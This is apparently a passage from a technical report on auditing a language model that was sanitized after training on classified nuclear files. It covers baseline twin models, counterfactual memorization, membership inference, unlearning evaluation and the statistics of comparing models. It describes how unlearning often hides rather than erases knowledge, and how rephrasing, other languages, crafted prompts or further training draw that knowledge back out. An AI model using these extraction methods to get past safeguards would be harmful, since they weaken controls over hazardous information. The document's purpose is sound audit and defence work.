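Public models may know less than the open literature contains because some developers remove hazardous text before training. Typically, a program scores each document and discards any that score above a chosen threshold. This can remove harmless material on the same subjects, such as a thesis on brittle alloys that mentions weapons in its introduction. Anthropic says it filters its training data using classification and other methods, but doesn't list the subjects it removes.

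Filtering a public model's training data makes a sanitized model appear to retain more classified knowledge than it does. In the earlier invented test, the sanitized model answered 120 of 200 questions correctly and the public model 112. If the public model's developer had filtered out most writing on nuclear engineering, the public model might have answered only 90. The apparent residue would then rise from eight answers to 30, although the sanitized model hadn't changed. The reviewer can check for this by giving the public model the relevant open documents and asking the questions again. If its score returns to about 112, those 22 answers were already publicly available.

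A reviewer who tests a public model only through its ordinary website may similarly mistake refusals for a lack of knowledge. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. For several of its biological tests, Anthropic used an earlier version without safeguards against harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. To avoid the same problem, the developer of the public model would have to give the reviewer a version that doesn't refuse the test questions.

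All of these comparisons also go out of date, because public models may now routinely give answers that none could give in 2024. When NNSA began its tests that year, Claude 3 Sonnet was a reasonable example of what a public model could do. By September 2026, Anthropic had released a far more capable model whose knowledge extended to June of that year. Zhang and Henderson argue that models become more likely to produce Restricted Data as they approach the ability of a physics undergraduate like Phillips, and frontier models have since gone well past that level.

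People can also derive more from public sources by using AI models. In one exercise in Anthropic's system card, teams had 16 hours to plan, with AI help, how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The three person-years that Livermore's physicists needed are therefore a poor guide to how long similar work would take today.

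If the sanitized model learned the −31 °C figure from classified tests in 2026, the figure would still count as residue even if every public model can work it out by 2028, but it would be less worrying.

The reviewer should therefore record the date and conditions of each finding. For Sealant Q, the file might say that the figure appeared in one journal in 1971, that four named public models did not give it when tested in September 2026, and that a polymer chemist without AI derived it to within three degrees in a week. The journal will still be in the library in 2030, but a developer could convert the photographed page to text next month, and the next generation of public models might then reproduce the figure.

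## Building a comparison model that never saw the classified data

In the invented test of 200 questions, the sanitized model got 120 right and a public model got 112. If the public model is smaller or older than the sanitized one, part of the eight-answer gap comes from that difference. The reviewer needs a baseline model, meaning a comparison model that never trained on the classified files. It should resemble the sanitized model in every other way.

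### The effect of the classified files

How would this model answer if the laboratory had left out the classified files and kept everything else the same? Statisticians call this a counterfactual question, because it concerns something that didn't happen. Write *D* for the unclassified training data, *C* for the classified files, *A* for the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model, and *s* for a model's score on a question *q*. The effect of the classified files on that question is

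effect(*q*) = E[*s*(*A*(*D* + *C*), *q*)] − E[*s*(*A*(*D*), *q*)].

The score might be the share of 100 attempts in which the model gives the right answer. *D* appears in both terms, so whatever the model could learn from the thesis on brittle alloys cancels out. *A* covers the model's size, the number of training steps, the sanitizing and everything else except the data. E stands for the average over many training runs, because two runs on identical data produce different models. Training programs typically start from random weights and shuffle the text.

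The classified report gives a figure of 437 parts per million for Alloy K. Suppose three models trained with the files produce that figure in 70, 55 and 61 of 100 attempts, an average of 62. Three models trained without the files produce it in 4, 0 and 8 of 100 attempts, an average of 4. Training with the files therefore raises the average rate by 58 percentage points.

An average can also hide an effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as one draw from a range of possible models. In a collection of handwritten digits, they found images whose removal greatly changed the spread of results but hardly moved the average. Training on classified tests of Sealant Q might likewise lead half of the models to put the probability that the hardener causes the cracking near one, and the other half to put it near zero. The average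 probability would barely move, even though some of the models would contain the secret.

The reviewer has one particular model to judge, so this matters. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of any prediction about a model into two parts:

E[(prediction − result)²] = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the result across runs.

A better method can bring the prediction closer to the average, but it can't reduce the variance, which comes from random differences between training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variance by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the same data always produces the same model. They can then ask how this specific model would have turned out with different data.

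Their method calculates the answer without training a second model. When they dropped random 1% subsets of the data used to further train a two-billion-weight model, the method's predictions correlated with the true results at 0.97. Removing a whole subject is a bigger change than dropping a random 1%, so a laboratory should probably use such a calculation to check a baseline, not to replace it.

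Even when the randomness is held fixed, changing one batch of text slightly alters the rest of training, and a few answers will change for reasons unrelated to what the batch contained. The laboratory should train several baselines if it can.

### Counterfactual memorization

The idea of measuring a language model's memory by leaving documents out comes from Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They adapted a definition that Feldman had proposed in 2020 for models that sort items into classes. For a document *x*, it is

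mem(*x*) = average of *M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) over subsets *S* that contain *x* − average of *M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) over subsets *S* that do not.

Here *S* is a random part of the training data, and *M* is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the real text up to that point. For each of three collections (news, web pages and Wikipedia), Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so they could score every document with the same 400 models. Training two models that differ by a single document would be simpler, but random variation between runs would hide the document's effect, and every document would need its own pair.

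Common knowledge scores low on this measure because models that never saw the document learn it from other documents. Removing one page that places Paris in France changes nothing, since the same fact appears on thousands of others. In the news collection, an article in capital letters about employment discrimination scored 0.65, while an article about stock options, written from a widely shared template, scored 0.04. The density of Alloy K would score close to zero because it is in a handbook, while the figure of 437 would score higher. Most earlier measures counted how much training text a model could repeat, so they gave high scores to familiar phrases and public facts.

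The reviewer's questions are not documents from the archive, so the reviewer needs a variant that Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual influence, which uses the same subtraction to measure how training on one text changes performance on another. In their models, strong influence usually came with a large overlap in wording. They suspected that more capable models would also carry information between documents that share meaning but not wording, and a reviewer of a modern model should assume that they do.

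Discounting repeated text has a drawback, because an archive also contains repeated text. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-weight model on random halves of a set of 1,500 questions with answers. Some of the answers had four near-copies in the set, each with a single token changed. Leaving out one such answer had about a third of the effect of leaving out a unique one, since the near-copies taught the model almost the same thing. Judged by the influence of a single record, the repeated answers therefore looked less memorized than the unique ones, even though the models reproduced the repeated ones about five times as closely when asked the questions.

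Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at how much every training record influences an answer, not just the record that contains it. For unique answers, the most influential record had, on average, nine times the influence of the second most influential. For repeated answers, the ratio was only 1.3.

Weapons archives presumably contain many drafts, revisions and summaries. If a 1976 summary repeats the findings of the 1974 report, leaving out only the report would make the report look harmless, because the model could still learn its findings from the summary. The baseline therefore has to omit the whole classified collection, which is why *C* stands for all the files.

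### Four possible baselines

The best baseline is an exact twin of the reviewed model, which the laboratory trains in the same way, with the same starting weights and data order, but without the classified files. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides public pairs of this kind with 1 and 8 billion weights. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. The whole family of models took about 200,000 A100 GPU-hours.

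A nuclear laboratory could build its comparison model with far less computing by repeating only its own stage of training. Sandia's dataset is so much smaller than the one Meta used for Llama 3 that, for a model of the same size, each pass through the data would take about one hundred-thousandth of the computing Meta used. If a laboratory instead mixes classified files into the training from the start, its comparison model will take as much computing as the original model.

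The comparison model needs other text in place of the classified files. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights with and without text on hazardous biology, using 550 billion tokens for each. For one of their filtered models, they replaced the documents removed from the final stage with harmless ones containing similar scientific terms, to keep the amount of science about the same. If a nuclear laboratory replaces classified metallurgy with unrelated text, such as recipes, general skill in metallurgy will appear to be an effect of the classified files. If it uses unclassified metallurgy, most of that skill will cancel out, leaving mainly the specific content. Training one comparison model of each kind would let the reviewer report the effects on general skill and specific content separately.

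A retrained reference is trained on the same data as the twin, with the same settings, but in a different order. It takes just as much computing, so a laboratory would normally use it instead of the twin only if it had lost the record of the original order. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and using one saved just before the model saw its first classified file takes almost no extra computing. An unrelated public model also takes little computing if its weights are available, but it differs from the model being tested in nearly every way.

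| Baseline | Extra cost | What still differs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | One more run of every stage that used or followed the classified files | Accidents of the run, and the text that fills the gap | Small and mostly random |
| Retrained reference | The same | The order of the data as well | Slightly larger, mostly random |
| Earlier checkpoint | Almost none | All later unclassified training, and the sanitizing | Overstates residue if the later training helped, and understates it if the sanitizing did damage |
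| Unrelated public model | Almost none | Data, size, design, computing and refusals | Could be large in either direction |

Developers can also design a model so that one training run yields a version with the sensitive knowledge and a version without it, which serves as the baseline. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes one approach, in which training confines the sensitive knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer can later remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports a test on a model with about 800 million weights. Four sensitive subjects together made up 1% of its training data, and each had a module that could be switched on or off.

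This would avoid the expense of training a separate twin, but unlike that approach, it relies on the confinement working. If any classified knowledge reached the shared weights, both versions would contain it and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

### How much a worse baseline loses

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured what happens as the baseline becomes less like the exact twin. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) trained it on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a separate stage, and published the training data, code and checkpoints.

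The researchers reran the 50-billion-token stage from AI2's checkpoint, with the same text in the same order, but swapped their own documents into about 0.2% of the positions. AI2's published model had the same training except for those documents, so it served as the comparison model, and the researchers had to train only the altered one.

The documents came in 7,814 pairs, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally easy for the model to predict before this training. A coin flip decided which one the model was trained on. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and the chosen one was used only once. To check that the documents were new, the team searched all of the model's earlier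 training data for shared passages of 40 words or more.

The researchers calculated each document's gain by taking its average log-probability per token in the altered model and subtracting the twin's. They then compared this with the gain of the document's partner, which neither model had trained on. Training on a document a single time raised its log-probability by 0.0221 per token more than its partner's, or about 2% more probability per token. The trained document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

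The researchers then repeated the comparison with worse baselines. AI2 had also run the stage with the data in another order, which supplied a retrained reference, and the checkpoint from before the stage was publicly available. The table shows how well each baseline separates documents the model trained on from those it didn't. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen trained document scores above an untrained one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm.

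| Baseline | Ranking score | Share of the twin's advantage over guessing | Documents caught at a 1% false alarm rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 100% | 3.8% | 13 |
| Retrained reference | 0.745 | 92% | 3.7% | 14 |
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.603 | 39% | 1.3% | 87 |
| None | 0.519 | 7% | 1.4% | Not given |

Losing the record of the data's order makes little difference, but a laboratory that kept only the earlier checkpoint has lost most of the signal. The row without a baseline uses the model's plain log-probability, and the best of the other scores that need no baseline reached 0.566. Banaei and colleagues did not test an unrelated public model. They also warn that their retrained reference used exactly the same data as AI2's run, which a laboratory with incomplete records could not do.

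Even comparison with the exact twin rarely identified a single document, because the effect of one exposure varies so much between documents. When a few dozen documents were tested together, the result was clear. This fits with Zhang and colleagues needing many models because they wanted a score for each document.

Documents that neither model had trained on gained too, because the altered model had become better at predicting scientific papers in general. Such papers made up about 90% of the inserted text, and those that the researchers held back gained 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that training on a particular paper added. Differences in hardware and software between the two runs may also have contributed, though the largest gain was in the subject that received the most text.

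A laboratory that compares its model with a twin will therefore measure both familiarity with the subject and knowledge of particular records. To separate them, it needs documents of the same kind that neither model trained on. Using a different kind of document can make the result wrong. When the researchers compared 13 of the held-back papers with StackExchange posts, their test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers.

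The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.73 per token for papers included 32 times, so a figure that recurs throughout a nuclear archive should leave a much stronger trace than one that appears once. The effect also faded as training continued. By the end of the stage, documents from the first sixth had lost about four-fifths of their initial effect, while those from the last sixth had lost about a fifth. Classified files that come last, as Sandia's do, are followed by little training that could weaken their effect.

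The researchers used AI2's standard recipe to turn both trained models into assistants, and about 89% of the average effect remained. Ordinary post-training of this kind is therefore a poor substitute for sanitizing.

The study measured how well one small model predicts documents, not whether it can answer questions about them. An exploratory comparison suggests that this difference matters. When the researchers trained the model on papers in one text format and tested it on the same papers in another, only about a third of the effect remained. The ranking of the baselines would probably hold for a larger model and for questions, but the numbers of pairs should not be applied to either.

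### How a baseline can go wrong

If the reviewed model and the comparison model both trained on the leaked page of the 1974 report, the page's effect cancels out, as it should. But if only the comparison model trained on it, as could happen with a newer public model, the leak will hide knowledge that the reviewed model retained from the classified data.

Misfiled documents are probably a greater risk. If an engineer's unmarked summary of the 1974 report sits in a folder of unclassified laboratory papers, the laboratory will treat it as part of *D*, both models will train on it, and comparing them will not detect the secret. The laboratory should therefore search the unclassified data for text that overlaps with the classified files. Wei and colleagues ran such a search before training the Hubble models and removed 7,540 web documents, less than 0.002% of the total.

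A search for matching text won't catch everything, because a model can learn a passage from altered versions of it. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment that trained a model on such versions. Their model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, though it had never seen them in that form. If the search finds a page that really is public, the laboratory should keep it in both models' training data and record it, because deleting it only from the comparison model's data would make public knowledge look like leftover classified knowledge.

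Text written by another AI model can also carry classified information into the baseline. A laboratory might use an earlier classified model to clean up scanned papers or write practice questions, and then train the twin on the results. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on film reviews or news stories and had it write new ones. Using only the new text, they could identify which records the model had trained on better than by guessing, with ranking scores of 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news. The trace was weaker in the text than in the model itself, where a planted record needed only an eighth as many copies to be equally detectable.

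Reading the text may not reveal the problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love an animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. A second model trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the text expressed dislike of it. A preference for an animal is not a technical fact, and the effect may depend on the training method. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this kind of transfer to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Still, the avoidance of nickel coatings in the earlier example is a similar habit.

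The safest rule is to exclude from the twin's training data any text generated by a model that trained on classified files. The rule also applies to scores, because training the twin on such a model's grades teaches it which answers that model rates highly. If the laboratory can't avoid using the text, it can adapt a check from *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), in which auditors train a separate model on the suspect text and test that model for traces of the original data.

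Training the two models with unequal amounts of computing produces a different kind of error. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models of various sizes. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. A low score on a subject can therefore come from missing data or from too little training, and the reviewer can't tell which from the score alone. If the laboratory stops the twin's training early to save money, the twin will know less about everything, including Alloy K, and the reviewer will mistake the shortfall for residue. Swapping documents one for one, as Banaei and colleagues did, avoids this. The reviewer can check for unequal training by testing both models on subjects far from the archive,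 where they should score about the same.

Skipping the sanitizing step for the twin tends to cause the opposite error, hiding classified residue. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on their larger model, aiming to erase half of the most-repeated inserted texts and spare the other half. None brought the model down to its twin's level on the target texts without also damaging its knowledge of the texts it should have spared. Suppose a twin that never went through sanitizing gets 112 questions right. If sanitizing leaves 12 classified answers in the reviewed model but destroys 12 others it had learned from textbooks, that model will also get 112 right, and the reviewer will see no residue.

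The twin should therefore go through the same sanitizing, but with different text. Unlearning trains a model on the text it should forget, so using the same files would expose the twin to classified material and might even teach it which answers to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to run the same number of unlearning steps on the twin with unclassified laboratory reports of a similar kind and length. This imitates the damage from unlearning imperfectly, because forgetting something a model knows well may do more damage than forgetting something it barely knows. The reviewer should test the twin before and after this step and report both scores.

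### What to save before the classified training starts

Developers have already released models without an adequate baseline. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model of genetic sequences, left the genomes of certain viruses out of its training data as a precaution. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, or therefore how much the precaution achieved.

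Banaei and colleagues could build their comparison only because AI2 had kept and published the weights from before the stage, the optimizer state, the data files and the random seed. The optimizer state is a set of running averages that the training program uses to decide the size of each step, and the random seed is the number from which the program generates the order of the data. The researchers used digital fingerprints of their files to confirm that nothing had changed between restarts.

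A laboratory should save all of this, along with the position of every classified passage and a copy of the model from just before sanitizing. It should store the public text rather than a list of web addresses, because pages change and disappear.

It should also keep the exact version of the training software. AI2's settings file gives one value as 0.00001, but the program never passes that value on and uses 0.0001 instead. Someone who rebuilt the run from the settings file alone, with newer software, might get a different model. The hardware should be recorded too. AI2 used 256 chips for the stage, while Banaei and colleagues used 16 and could not fully separate the effect of such differences from the effect of the data.

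Saving checkpoints at regular intervals is also worth the disk space. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes a way to estimate counterfactual memorization from the checkpoints of a single run, which would help a laboratory that can't afford to train a comparison model. The method gave similar patterns for models of different sizes, so a laboratory could also learn something about a large model from a pair of small models, one trained with the classified data and one without.

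In a federated project, each laboratory would have to save these records for its own share, and every laboratory would have to help build the twin. They could then train more twins, each omitting only one laboratory's files, to help the reviewer trace residue to the archive it came from.

A laboratory that keeps good records can train a twin years later, but it has to hold documents out before the original training begins. It should pair up a few hundred classified documents by subject, length and format, and choose at random which of each pair the model will see. Any drafts and summaries of a held-back document must stay out as well. The reviewer can later use the held-back documents to separate knowledge of particular records from general familiarity with the subject, as Banaei and colleagues did.

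## Testing both models and measuring the difference

Once the laboratory has a baseline, the reviewer can ask both models the same questions and compare their answers. Most of the work is in writing the questions, because a badly written test can show a gap between the models when there is no residue, or fail to detect residue that exists.

### Writing the questions

Only people with clearance can write the questions, since they need the classified files to know the right answers. The finished test will be classified too. The questions should come in matched groups of three, covering a public fact, a classified fact and a plausible falsehood, all on the same subject and equally detailed. For Alloy K, the first question might be about its density, which is in a handbook. The second is whether the alloy turns brittle at 437 parts per million of the impurity, the figure in the 1974 report. The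 third is the same as the second, but with a figure of 610.

If the two models differ on the public questions, the cause is probably something other than the classified files, such as damage from the sanitizing or a shortfall in the baseline's training. The false statements help identify a model that accepts any precise figure. If the classified figure were 437, a model that accepted it in 90 of 100 attempts but also accepted 610 in 88 would have given little evidence of knowing the correct one.

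*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of unlearning built on similar lines. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on the result. Since the authors don't exist, the models could not have learned about them anywhere else. *TOFU* checks whether a model has forgotten an author by comparing the probability the model gives to a true answer with the average probability it gives to false answers in the same format. The true answer is reworded first, because training on a particular sentence inflates that sentence's probability. The same comparison would show whether a sanitized model still gives 437 a higher probability than other figures when it declines to name one.

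The false answers have to resemble the true ones in style, which is hard to do. In a first attempt at TOFU, GPT-4 gave most of the fictional authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and often put words like "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. A model can learn these patterns and use them to guess. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors and found that it got better at questions about the others, although it had learned nothing about them. A cleared colleague from another field can check for such clues by guessing which figure in each group is real. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the wording reveals which figures are real.

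The writers should draw the facts at random from an inventory of the archive, since the ones experts remember best may not be typical. They should also include facts from the documents that the laboratory held back from training, which neither model has seen. They should ask for some facts in open questions as well as multiple-choice ones. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that models with the same multiple-choice score after unlearning could differ significantly in how much they revealed in open answers.

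### Asking and grading

Both models should get the same wording, settings, tools and number of attempts, with more than one attempt per question. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, notes that a model may fail to produce a forgotten answer while still giving it a high probability, so a single fixed answer can understate what the model retains. Repetition also reduces noise. In an idealized case in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows that asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Further repetition in that case can never cut the variance by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be on the test. Miller advises against lowering the randomness setting to get steadier answers, since this changes the behavior under test.

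The graders should not know which model gave which answer. Someone else can mix the answers together and remove anything that identifies the model, such as a stock phrase of refusal. The reviewer should also set the grading rules before anyone sees the answers, because the rules can change the score. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored the same model output with two different software rules for picking out the final answer, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems went from 23% to 57%.

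It also helps to try the test on cases where the answer is known. The method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on an earlier one that included a null test, which compared two samples from the same model, and positive controls, where there was a real difference to find. Here the null test could compare two twins, and the positive control could be the laboratory's model before it was sanitized. If the test finds no classified knowledge in that original model, finding none in the sanitized one is not evidence that the sanitizing worked.

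### Equal effort for both models

Unlearning tends to hide facts instead of removing them, so the reviewer has to try hard to draw them out of the sanitized model, for example by rephrasing the questions, designing special prompts or training the model further.

These efforts can also put knowledge into the model. Feng and colleagues showed that a specially designed prompt can itself carry answers. Their prompt raised an ordinary model's score on a multiple-choice test from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nobody had removed anything from that model for the prompt to recover. Further training can also add knowledge, either directly or through clues like those in the questions about invented authors. A reviewer who tests only the sanitized model therefore can't tell recovered knowledge from new knowledge.

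Giving the baseline the same extra training distinguishes new learning from what the sanitized model already had. Suppose the baseline's score on the classified questions then rises from 50% to 56%, and the sanitized model's from 52% to 70%. The baseline had no classified knowledge to recover, so its 6-point gain came from new learning. The sanitized model probably learned about as much, so the other 12 points of its gain probably came from something it already had. This assumes that the two models learn at the same pace, which may be false if the sanitizing did damage that a little training repairs. Scores on the public questions offer a check, because such damage should affect them too.

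Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used this kind of comparison in *OpenUnlearning*, a successor to TOFU, to test the usual measures of unlearning. They gave the same further training to models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and to a model that had never learned them. Many of the models that had supposedly forgotten the facts picked them up faster than the one that had never learned them, even though they had scored well on those measures.

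The reviewer's team must put equal effort into testing both models. If it spends a month devising prompts for the sanitized model and an afternoon on the baseline, it will appear to find residue even if there is none. Reusing the sanitized model's best prompts on the baseline isn't enough, because the team chose them for working well on the sanitized model. Each model should have its own prompt search, with the same staff time and computing. Afterwards, the laboratory should destroy the copies that received extra training or keep them under full classification controls, since they may reveal more than the model under review.

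### How much unlearning tests miss

The standard of comparison in unlearning research is a model retrained without the unwanted data, which Maini and colleagues call a retain model. It serves the same purpose as the reviewer's baseline, but few developers have one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes such retraining as infeasible for modern language models and says that evaluators rely on substitutes. A laboratory that trains on its classified files last avoids most of the expense of retraining.

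The substitutes tend to make unlearning look more effective than it is. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) compares an existing test with a broader set of questions on the same topics, and every unlearning method it examined did worse on the broader set. The models had learned to suppress answers to particular forms of question but still held the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which just paraphrasing the questions could raise supposedly unlearned models' scores tenfold.

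Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measured the problem against retain models. Their scale is

retained share = (unlearned − retain) / (original − retain),

where each term is the average probability that one of the models gives to the correct answers. A result of 0 means that the unlearned model does no better than one that never learned the facts, and 1 means that the unlearning achieved nothing. The researchers taught models facts in one language and then applied three unlearning methods in that language. When they asked in the same language, the methods seemed to have removed between 97% and 100% of the knowledge. When they asked and scored answers in other languages, the share of languages in which removal reached even 90% was 71% for the best method and 18% for the worst. In the language where each method did worst, between a quarter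 and three quarters of the knowledge remained.

Measures of forgetting can also fail to show whether a model knows something. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with a set of facts and 30 without, then checked how well twelve common measures separated the two groups. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1, the results ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. TOFU's comparison of true and false answers scored highest, at 0.95, and word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one scored 0.79. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this kind of check to models that handle images as well as text, on the grounds that measures used on those models can also miss target knowledge.

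No standard correction, such as doubling whatever a test finds, can make up for the shortfall, because its size depends on the unlearning method and the questions. Some of the studies that recovered forgotten facts may also have taught the models those facts, so Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests can overstate as well as understate what a model retains. They also found that one attack appeared to recover a great deal when they scored the letter a model chose (53.9% correct) but much less when they graded its written answers (26.3%). A reviewer should report results for each format and distrust any finding that appears in only one.

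### A gap of two points

Suppose the reviewer asks both models 600 questions about classified facts and counts one graded answer from each. The results, again invented, look like this:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanitized model right** | 282 | 30 |
| **Sanitized model wrong** | 18 | 270 |

The sanitized model gets 312 right, or 52%, and the baseline 300, or 50%. The gap comes entirely from the 48 questions on which they disagree. Miller recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each question, which is +1 if only the sanitized model is right, −1 if only the baseline is, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these differences is 48/600 − (12/600)² = 0.0796, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.0796/600), or about 1.15 percentage points. The 95% interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 1.15, or roughly −0.3 to +4.3 points. If the reviewer had kept only the two totals,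 they would have had to treat the models' results as independent, and the interval would have been −3.7 to +7.7 points.

Because the interval includes zero, the laboratory could truthfully report that it found no significant difference. But the interval also includes a gap of 4 points, or 24 questions. A test of six questions would almost never find a significant difference either, and nobody would accept that as proof that a model was clean. Whether the difference in this example counts as significant can also depend on the calculation used. If the reviewer asks only whether the sanitized model knows more, one standard formula puts the chance of such a lopsided split by luck at 4%, which is significant at the usual 5% threshold, while an exact calculation puts it at 6%, which is not.

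TOFU's main measure of forgetting can make a model appear to have forgotten simply because the test is small. The measure is a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large between the unlearned model and the retain model if there were really none. Maini and colleagues read a high value as strong forgetting. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximate formula for it, 2 × exp(−*nD*²), where *n* is the number of questions and *D* measures how far apart the two models' results are. TOFU uses tests of both 400 and 40 questions. If *D* is 0.15, the formula gives about 0.0002 for 400 questions, a clear failure to forget, but about 0.8 for 40 questions, which looks like excellent forgetting.

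In equivalence testing, the reviewer declares in advance the largest acceptable gap, called the margin, and assumes that the true gap is at least that big until the data show otherwise. The models count as equivalent only if the data rule out a gap that big in either model's favor, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. In practice, the 90% interval must lie entirely inside the margin. In the example, that interval runs from about +0.1 to +3.9 points, so the sanitized model fails at a margin of 1 point and would also fail at 3. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) suggests reporting the tightest margin that the data support instead of a pass or a fail. Here it is 3.9 points, or about 23 questions.

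A stricter verdict needs many more questions. At the same 8% rate of disagreement, narrowing the 95% interval to plus or minus 1 point takes 1.96² × 0.08 / 0.01², or about 3,100. Even that is too few to plan on passing at a margin of 1 point, since a small chance gap in either direction would push the interval over the edge. Singh's formula for planning an equivalence test is

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*d* / *m*)²,

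where *d* is the rate of disagreement and *m* the margin. It gives about 4,950 questions for this case and is meant to provide an 80% chance of passing if the models are truly equal. In fact it provides that chance for each of the two halves of the test. The chance of passing both is only about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 6,850 questions.

The number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. If the disagreement fell to 2%, about 770 questions would be enough instead of 3,100. Some of the 48 disagreements are probably due to chance, so averaging many attempts per question makes each question more informative and may be easier than finding thousands more facts.

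However, several questions from the same report provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions, because a model that remembers the report may get them all right. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. If the standard error rose by only half in the example, the interval would widen to −1.4 to +5.4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

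Testing the original model shows how much of its advantage from the classified files remains after sanitizing. If it answered 420 of the 600 questions correctly, the files had given it an advantage of 120 correct answers over the baseline, and the sanitized model keeps 12 of those. That is a tenth on Skow and colleagues' scale, applied to correct answers instead of probabilities. Given the interval, the true share could plausibly be anything from none to about a fifth.

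### Looking at single questions

Three retained secrets among 600 questions would move the score by half a point, less than half the standard error in the example. A margin of 1 point also allows the model to retain any six secrets. An equivalence test can support a claim about the classified material as a whole, but it can't show that the model hasn't retained a particular fact.

Averages are even less informative when gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between AI models and compressed versions of them, which take up less memory. In 145 of these comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. In the same way, damage from sanitizing a model can lower its scores on some questions and hide the effect of retained secrets on others.

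The reviewer should therefore compare the models question by question, using several twins to measure how much answers vary by chance. Suppose the laboratory has trained 19 twins, and the reviewer asks them and the sanitized model every question 100 times. Each twin gives the correct impurity level for Alloy K between 0 and 9 times, while the sanitized model gives it 62 times, which is hard to explain without the 1974 report. On another question, the twins score between 20 and 70 and the sanitized model scores 72, which is also the highest score but very weak evidence of leftover classified knowledge.

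Nineteen twins may be affordable if the classified stage was short. It is better to train new ones than to repeat the sanitizing on one twin with different random choices. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, give the variance of an average over *I* trained models, each put through unlearning *J* times, as

(training variance + unlearning variance / *J*) / *I*.

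Raising *J* shrinks only the second term. In their experiments with image classifiers, the first term was usually larger. A laboratory also can't assume that a sanitizing method that worked on one model will work as well on the next.

Comparing hundreds of questions separately produces false alarms. Even if the sanitized model had retained nothing, it would come first of the 20 by luck on about one question in 20, or 30 of the 600. If three other questions revealed real secrets, more than nine in ten of the flagged questions would still be false alarms. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections and applies them to every comparison, including those the user would rather not report. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results,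 which suits this review better because missing a secret is usually worse than checking a false alarm.

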